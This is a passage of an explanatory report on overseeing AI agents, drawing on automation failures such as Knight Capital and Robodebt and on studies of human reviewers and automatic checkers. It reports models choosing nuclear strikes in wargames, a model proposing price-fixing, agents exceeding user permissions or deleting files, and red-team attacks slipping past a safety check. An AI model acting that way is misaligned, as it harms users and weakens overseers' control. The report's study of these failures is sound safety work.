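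A deeper problem is that military decisions often have no agreed right answer. Microsoft could score MAI-DxO against diagnoses that doctors had already confirmed, but historians still argue about whether particular threats in the Cuban missile crisis made war more or less likely. Escalating isn't always a mistake, since a state that never responds to an attack may invite another. The share of games that ended in nuclear strikes is therefore not an error rate like MAI-DxO's 17%. But it does show that three leading models did not treat nuclear weapons as off limits under these rules. That is a good reason not to give such models authority over weapons, since a nuclear strike can't be undone.

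### From solving a case to looking after a patient

Someone who writes a test case has already done part of a doctor's work by deciding that the patient is ill, collecting the relevant facts and choosing where the case ends. A doctor in charge of a patient has to decide when to check on the patient again, follow up a missing blood result, notice that a drug isn't working and weigh that patient's needs against those of other patients on the ward.

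Catching mistakes later can matter more than getting the first diagnosis right. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of first diagnoses right and later catches three-quarters of the mistakes because the treatment fails. That leaves 5% of patients with a wrong diagnosis. An AI that gets 90% right but never reconsiders would score higher on a test like Microsoft's, but it would leave 10% of patients with a wrong diagnosis.

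Current AI could follow up too, if its scaffold reminded it to check on each patient and kept good records. But longer jobs give some reason for caution, since Luna, the AI shop manager, lost track of its staff handbook for months. A medical agent that lost track of a patient's allergy in the same way could do serious harm. Decisions also change the situation the AI faces next. In the crisis games, a model that threatened its rival on one turn often faced a more hostile rival on the next, and a patient who has a bad reaction to a drug may stop taking any medication.

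A trial of this kind of responsibility would follow the same patients for months. An AI would manage a common condition such as high blood pressure, choosing from approved drugs and deciding when to order tests, while doctors managed a randomly chosen comparison group. Other doctors would watch both groups and step in if a patient was in danger. The researchers would count missed test results, emergency visits and interventions, and measure how well each group's blood pressure was controlled.

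## What do earlier automation failures show?

Automated systems caused very large losses long before AI agents existed. Two of the best-documented cases come from financial markets and two from government benefits. In all four, the software followed fixed rules and acted without anyone approving individual actions. The faults were fairly simple, but the software repeated them thousands or millions of times before anyone stopped it.

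### How old code cost Knight Capital $460 million

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, automatically split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router failed badly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traced the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

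The trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if someone had switched Power Peg on, it would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

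In July 2012, Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

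On the morning of the launch, from about 8:01, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending small orders long after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

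Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an internal account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and in one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

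A second technician could have caught the missing update. A program that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have detected the problem once trading began. Some of Knight's trading strategies already shut down automatically when their results went outside set limits, so the firm knew how to build such a halt. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by accidentally trading on test data. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send wrong orders.

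Knight paid a $12 million fine to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC said the case was its first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks. Knight's trading loss was 38 times as large as the fine, so the risk of such a loss was already a much stronger reason to install better controls.

### How a five-second pause ended the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the CFTC, the American futures regulator. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before it recovered. The regulators described programs that made the fall worse by reacting to one another, and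 did not blame a malfunction like the one at Knight.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises US regulators' final report on the crash. An investor wanted to protect a shareholding by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The investor could have managed the sale manually or given it to a broker, but used a program instead. Each minute, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went.

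The rule works if heavy trading means many people want to buy, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If other traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new buyers have appeared.

That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for about nine minutes. They then sold aggressively for three minutes, which raised the volume and made the selling program speed up. For the next minute and a half, WatersTechnology adds, the fast traders mostly passed contracts to each other because too few long-term investors were buying. *The Flash Crash*, a journal article on high-frequency trading, quotes the regulators' figures. The program sold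 about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45. By 2:45:28, the waiting orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level that morning.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price stopped falling and then rose. CME Group, which owns the exchange, later testified that the contracts and the matching shares had moved almost together until the pause. Share trading had no such safeguard, and shares kept falling steeply. CME had an obvious interest in crediting its own system, and the fall might have ended soon anyway. Still, the market that paused recovered before the closely linked one that didn't, which is fairly good evidence that the pause helped.

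The selling program's contribution is less clear. It finished selling within about 20 minutes, so it must have sold the other 40,000 contracts after 2:45, at more than twice its earlier pace, while the price was recovering. So its selling alone can't explain the crash, and the shortage of buyers probably mattered at least as much. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

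The seller could have switched the program off at any time, but the crucial part of the crash lasted a few minutes, and the danger came from how many firms' programs interacted. The regulators had far better data than any trader, yet they did not publish their explanation of the 6 May crash until 30 September, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The exchange's safeguard worked without anyone having to identify the cause.

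### How Australia billed people for debts they did not owe

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people who had received welfare benefits. Those totals come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). The software compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software recalculated their benefits as if they had earned the employer's figure in equal fortnightly amounts over the recorded period of employment, often a full year.

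Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the A$26,000 in wages comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count that average as income earned while the student was claiming benefits, and generate a demand for repayment. The method is accurate for someone with a steady income all year, but such a person is less likely to need benefits.

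A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They looked at the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt removed most of this work because the government's predicted savings depended on using fewer staff. From September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week.

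People now had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips up to five years old, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Department staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. People who had moved might never receive the letter but could still get a debt and a 10% penalty. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

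Officials had many chances to stop the scheme:

- In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income.
- In 2015, only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact, so it was predictable that many would get a debt by default.
- By January 2017, newspapers were full of demonstrably wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide.
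- In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not allowed. The department never had the advice finalised or acted on it.

The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court and its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. The commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

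Tribunal members had repeatedly overturned debts because averaging could not prove them. Each time, the department corrected that person's case but kept using the method for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them.

The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people and later agreed to refund debts based on averaging. It also paid about A$112 million in a 2022 settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. The court also noted many documented deaths connected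 to the debts, which refunds cannot reverse.

### How Michigan's software treated silence as fraud

The US state of Michigan used a $52 million system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could flag a claim, decide that the claimant had committed fraud, impose a penalty and start collecting the money, with no person involved.

*Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS decided that claimants had committed fraud. If an employer gave only a total for three months' pay, MiDAS spread it evenly over the 13 weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same when claimants ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for thinking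 they were entitled to benefits, even if they had denied giving false information. Penalties were up to four times the overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not return the questionnaire and received a demand for $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty.

Failing to reply is evidence of fraud only if dishonest people are less likely to reply than honest ones. Suppose an agency questions 1,000 people, 100 of whom committed fraud, and 60% of both the honest and the dishonest people don't reply. Of the 600 who don't reply, 60 committed fraud, which is 10%, the same share as among everyone questioned. In Michigan, some honest people could not have replied, because MiDAS sent letters to old addresses and kept using those addresses after the post office returned the mail. Others got an email that told them to check their account but didn't mention fraud.

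Reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an early review of less than half the cases. Michigan had flagged 53,633 cases, reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final review covered 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports these results:

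| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, reviewers reversed about 70% of the findings. In most of those cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly found that the person meant to cheat, and that finding of intent brought the large penalty.

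The lower reversal rate in the second row may mean that investigators caught some of the computer's mistakes. But the agency may also have sent them stronger cases, and 44% is still very high. According to the district court, staff who decided cases themselves could use the same logic trees as the software, which were fixed chains of if-then rules. The agency estimated that only 14.8% of the findings might have come from what the claimants' lawyers called "auto-adjudication", although its own review counted 64% as decided by computer. The definitions presumably differed, so it is hard to say exactly how much human judgement these cases received.

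A contractor had recommended automation partly to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the punishment was too harsh. Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions that August. It later began refunding $20.8 million, and Michigan's attorney general agreed to a separate $20 million settlement in 2022. Michigan Public reported that some people the state had wrongly accused could not claim a share of the settlement. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the state falsely accused about 40,000 people, and that they waited nearly nine years for the settlement.

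Claimants had a right to appeal. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court cited this right as one reason why two agency supervisors were immune from a lawsuit by four claimants. The court noted that the agency had sent notices to all four explaining how to object, and that it collected money only months or years later. But the right to appeal was of little use to anyone who learned of the accusation after the 30-day deadline.

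### What the failures have in common

| Case | What the software could do alone | Who could have stopped it | Time until it stopped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Send orders to buy and sell shares | Knight's managers and engineers | About 45 minutes | More than $460 million |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Sell 75,000 futures contracts at any price | The seller or the exchange | About 13 minutes, when the exchange paused trading | No agreed total; most prices recovered |
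| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Calculate debts and demand payment | Ministers and senior officials | More than four years | A$751 million wrongly collected, plus deaths and distress |
| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | Find fraud, impose penalties and collect money | Agency managers | 22 months | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed |

In the market cases, the software acted faster than people could work out what was wrong. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so stopping its router after five minutes would still have been too late to prevent a large loss.

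Automated systems can also do enormous harm slowly. Robodebt and MiDAS did so over months and years by repeating one mistake in case after case. If 100 caseworkers each handle 1,000 files and one misunderstands a rule, 1,000 people may get the wrong decision. If software handles all the files and contains the same error, it can affect all 100,000.

Knight's staff did not act on the warning emails they received because they didn't realise that the emails mattered, so better alerts might have saved Knight. Better alerts would have done little about Robodebt, because the Australian officials who failed to act on legal warnings understood them well enough to avoid publicising them.

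Knight also paid for its own mistake, and it stopped within the hour. In both government schemes, the agency expected to collect money, while other people suffered from its errors and had to prove their innocence. This difference may partly explain why those schemes lasted so much longer, although four cases are too few to establish that. A company that uses an AI agent to refuse refunds or pursue unpaid bills would have a similar conflict of interest.

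### Do these lessons apply to AI agents?

None of this software was AI in the current sense. The Australian government had hoped to use AI for Robodebt but dropped the idea after advisers warned that the data might not be good enough, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the royal commission called the system "extremely rigid" because it could never go beyond its coded rules. A current language model could read a payslip and detect that a job had ended in June. It might also recognise that 212 orders should not lead to 4 million trades. The specific errors in these cases are therefore a poor guide to what an AI agent would get wrong.

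Rigid software applies the same rules to every case, so after a failure investigators can find everyone it affected. Once Australia accepted that averaging was unlawful, the government could identify the debts based on it. Michigan's reviewers overturned every fraud finding that was based on a failure to reply. An AI agent that approves a refund in three runs and denies it in two leaves no such pattern, so its owner might have to re-examine each decision. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them. That would have exposed averaging quickly, but it would help less with a language model, whose weights don't contain a readable list of rules.

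Another objection is that people were to blame. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at the Australian university RMIT, argues in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that the failure was in human judgement about the machine's limits. This is largely right. Robodebt's main fault was its design, and more reliable software would have issued the same unlawful debts more efficiently. Managers' decisions probably also added to Zillow's losses. These failures are therefore weak evidence about whether AI is competent. But managers also choose what AI agents may do, and they can be just as tempted to cut the staff who would check the results.

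An AI agent could in principle object to an unlawful instruction, which Robodebt's software could not do. The vending-machine simulations give only limited reason to expect that it would, because Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal and later proposed it anyway. Legal reforms also do not fully remove the pressure on managers. Terry Carney, whose criticism of averaging influenced one of the tribunal rulings, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

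These four cases are more useful as evidence of how a fault grows after it occurs than of how often automation fails. Like collections of AI incidents, they can't show the failure rate, because they come from investigations of disasters by regulators and royal commissions. They also can't show whether people doing the same work would have caused more harm in total.

The strongest lesson for fast systems is that a limit must block the action automatically. Knight's staff had to check its $2 million limit against their screens, while the exchange's pause took effect without anyone stepping in. The same lesson applies to an AI agent that trades or pays faster than its owner can read, however capable the model is. The flash crash also shows that testing an agent alone can't reveal how it will behave among other agents that react to it. Market authorities have since added more automatic safeguards,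 but most other places where agents spend money have nothing similar.

A spending or trading limit would not have stopped Robodebt, because its debts averaged only about A$4,000 and each looked like a routine government claim. To find that kind of error, an organisation has to check a random sample of decisions against independent evidence, such as employers' payroll records. It also has to re-examine similar cases when an appeal succeeds, and not treat a person's silence as proof that a decision was correct.

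Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Before Robodebt, Australian officials called the recipient and asked the employer for details. A reviewer who did the same would have helped, but one who only confirmed that the software had followed its rules would have approved the student's debt, because the software had correctly divided A$26,000 by 26.

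## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Many firms respond to doubts about AI agents by having a person approve each action. In experiments, reviewers miss many errors, especially when nearly every request they see is harmless. They do better when they are more skilled at the task than the machine, and probably when they have few decisions to make and time to check them.

### Why watching a machine is hard

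Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on factories and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Experiments on attention had already shown that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

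Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no such preparation. The failure may also call for an unusual response, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never learn. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

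Bainbridge argues that a person who monitors an automated system "has been given an impossible task." Companies often install a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, who then can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents. They add that users have to supervise agents while doing their own work, and that an agent's plans and actions appear faster than anyone can read them. A bookkeeper who has spent two years approving an agent's payments may no longer know the suppliers well enough to spot a strange payment. This is a position paper, and the evidence that AI erodes professional skills is still preliminary, but there is better evidence that people's attention lapses.

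### When reviewers believe a wrong answer

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People who supervise AI agents have a similar incentive to approve requests, because approving one takes a click, while rejecting it means working out what to do instead.

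A more detailed experiment comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions about skin conditions. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also show how they handled the model's mistakes:

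| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The model was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians reached the right final answer in only 31 of them. This was a fairly easy form of review, because the physicians had settled on their own answer before seeing the model's. Someone approving an agent's payment usually sees the agent's proposal first.

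The cited sources made a large difference. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because the model had already persuaded them, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. An agent that attaches a plausible invoice to a wrong payment could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

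The physicians also rejected a lot of advice, so Chanda and colleagues don't describe this as blind deference. Rejecting good advice led to more errors than following bad advice did. The physicians kept a wrong answer 61 times when the model was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when the model was wrong. The model alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always agreeing with it.

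Other specialists also follow some bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate among the dermatology physicians, counted the same way, was about 2%. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists drop correct judgements more often, but it made their errors larger.

### When people and AI do better together

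*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

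The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One team had tested both situations with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
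| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a person does when approving an agent's action. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly change the results.

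The analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's agents existed. It also measures average performance, which is weak evidence about rare disasters. A reviewer who wrongly blocks a few good payments each month may still be worth employing if they also stop one that would empty a $2 million account.

Later medical trials suggest the same. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors using language models. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the other two, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but didn't clearly beat the AI alone. If models keep improving, there will be more tasks where giving a person the final say makes the average result worse.

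A different way of combining people and AI has done better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI made different errors, which partly cancelled out. A company could similarly have an employee and an agent code the same invoices separately, then investigate any disagreements. But the employee would still have to do all the work, so this makes sense only for a small number of important decisions.

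### How people supervise agents in practice

People approve fewer actions individually as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Part of the rise may come from people changing a default setting that required them to approve every action.

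Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be true, but people don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. In 17% of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

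Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure doesn't show how often reviewers miss dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

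The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automatic check. But the decline over a session fits what Bainbridge wrote about attention, and a developer near the end of a long day may not do much better.

People outside the software industry also often approve actions that go beyond the user's request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the excess ones. Most of them let the agent call the airport, which seems harmless, but about a third allowed it to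 read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet. Some may have welcomed the extra help, especially as the simulation involved no real money or data, so not every approval was necessarily an oversight.

Sometimes an approval request doesn't give the user enough information to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run an ordinary-looking script doesn't show the script's code.

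### How much can one person review?

Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each one. The checks would take eight hours and 20 minutes, with no breaks. Spending 15 seconds on each would halve that, but the employee would barely have time to open the invoice behind a payment, let alone call the supplier.

At 30 seconds each, the first 50 requests take 25 minutes. The employee would spend the rest of the day reviewing requests after that point, when Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. If one action a day is dangerous and the employee does no better than the testers, they will stop about one dangerous action a month. The company could split the work among 20 people so that nobody reviews more than 50 requests, but at the testers' best rate they would still miss about five in six of the dangerous ones.

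### Who gets the blame when review fails?

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. In his view, the policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can point to the official who signs each decision as proof that the system is safe, without showing that it is accurate or suitable for the job. At Michigan's unemployment agency, investigators handled some of the fraud cases from its software, but later reviewers reversed 44% of the findings in those cases.

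Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. A public process would then decide whether they may go ahead. The same demand could apply to newer duties, such as the EU's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI. But the existing human process may be worse than the algorithm, and an agency will keep using that process while it waits for proof, so it would be fairer to test both.

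A person who reviews an automated system's decisions can be blamed when it fails, even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person absorbs the blame in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it.

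In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. It had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

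Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor safety assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures to keep them attentive. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

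Vasquez neglected her job, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why someone in that role would stop paying attention, and Uber had her do it alone. An employee who approves 1,000 payments a day is in a similar position, and the company's records will show that employee's approval next to any bad payment.

### Better ways to use a reviewer's time

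One alternative is to send people only the risky actions. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the employee with 1,000 actions a day would have eight to check, which would take 80 minutes at ten minutes each. An agent that makes payments would probably take irreversible actions more often, because about half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering.

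People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for asking people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

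Filtering saves time, but there is less evidence that it makes people more careful. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions itself and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time, slightly more often than people who had to judge every action. A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The sessions were short, so they can't show how a filter would affect someone who otherwise faces hundreds of requests a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests will read them more carefully than one who gets five hundred, but its results come from modelling, not tests on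 people.

Checking a random sample of actions won't stop most individual errors, but it can reveal how common they are. Each day, the employee could choose 20 invoices at random and decide what to pay on them before looking at the agent's answers. If Michigan had checked even 50 of its fraud findings this way, it would almost certainly have discovered that most were wrong. The company could also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did. Bainbridge warned that making a machine fail more often to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it. Rare tests should do less damage, particularly if the company tells reviewers about each one afterwards.

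The best evidence supports using a second model as a checker. The automatic check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and it didn't get worse during long sessions. It missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Using both the check and the testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The automatic check also did better in real use. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen between the two, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they were doing. When the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the automatic check, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements.

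A checker must let harmless commands through as well as catch dangerous ones, and the experiment doesn't show how often this one would have blocked harmless commands. A checker may also share the weaknesses of the agent it supervises, as happened with the AI chief executive in Anthropic's vending business. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so supervision may become more difficult. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

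Delaying irreversible actions would give the person or the checker time to review them. If the deletions at PocketOS had taken effect after an hour instead of within nine seconds, the founder could probably have cancelled them. Bainbridge similarly thought people could handle a factory shutdown if the process could safely wait several minutes while they worked out what was wrong, but that faster failures needed an automatic response.

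There is little direct evidence on delays for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agent software, including Amazon's, that pauses before a consequential action until a person records a decision. This shows that companies can build such pauses, but not how many errors the pauses prevent. The five-second trading halt in the 2010 flash crash is more encouraging, though it helped by giving other traders time to respond, not by having someone review each order. A delay also achieves nothing if nobody checks the pending action. Anthropic took ten weeks to find Claude's false murder tip, so holding the form for a day would not have stopped it unless someone had been responsible for checking held forms.

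## Where do automated systems already act without approval?

Banks, stock exchanges, airlines and one large taxi company let software make important decisions without a person approving each one. Some of these systems have decades of results, which are the best evidence that automation can be trusted in this way.

### Screening card payments for fraud

When someone pays by card, the bank that issued it has a second or two to accept or refuse the payment. A fraud model scores the payment's risk by comparing it with the customer's usual spending and with known frauds. The bank's software approves payments with low scores, refuses those with high scores, and may ask the customer to confirm those in between. Visa's network alone carries hundreds of millions of payments a day, so people could not approve them one by one.

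A fraud model can be wrong often and still be useful, because most of its mistakes are easy to fix. Suppose 1,000 of every million payments are fraudulent, and a model blocks 80% of those along with 0.5% of the honest ones. It stops 800 frauds and refuses 4,995 honest payments, so 86% of its refusals are wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed about the same share of the fraud findings made by its computer system. A shopper whose payment is refused can confirm it by phone or use another card, while the people Michigan accused faced heavy penalties.

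Banks also find out about many of their errors within weeks, when customers dispute charges they didn't make. They learn less about refusals, because they can't tell whether a blocked payment was legitimate unless the customer contacts them. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, has put card fraud worldwide at between six and seven cents per $100 spent in most recent years. Fraud-detection models and the chips in cards both help keep that figure low.

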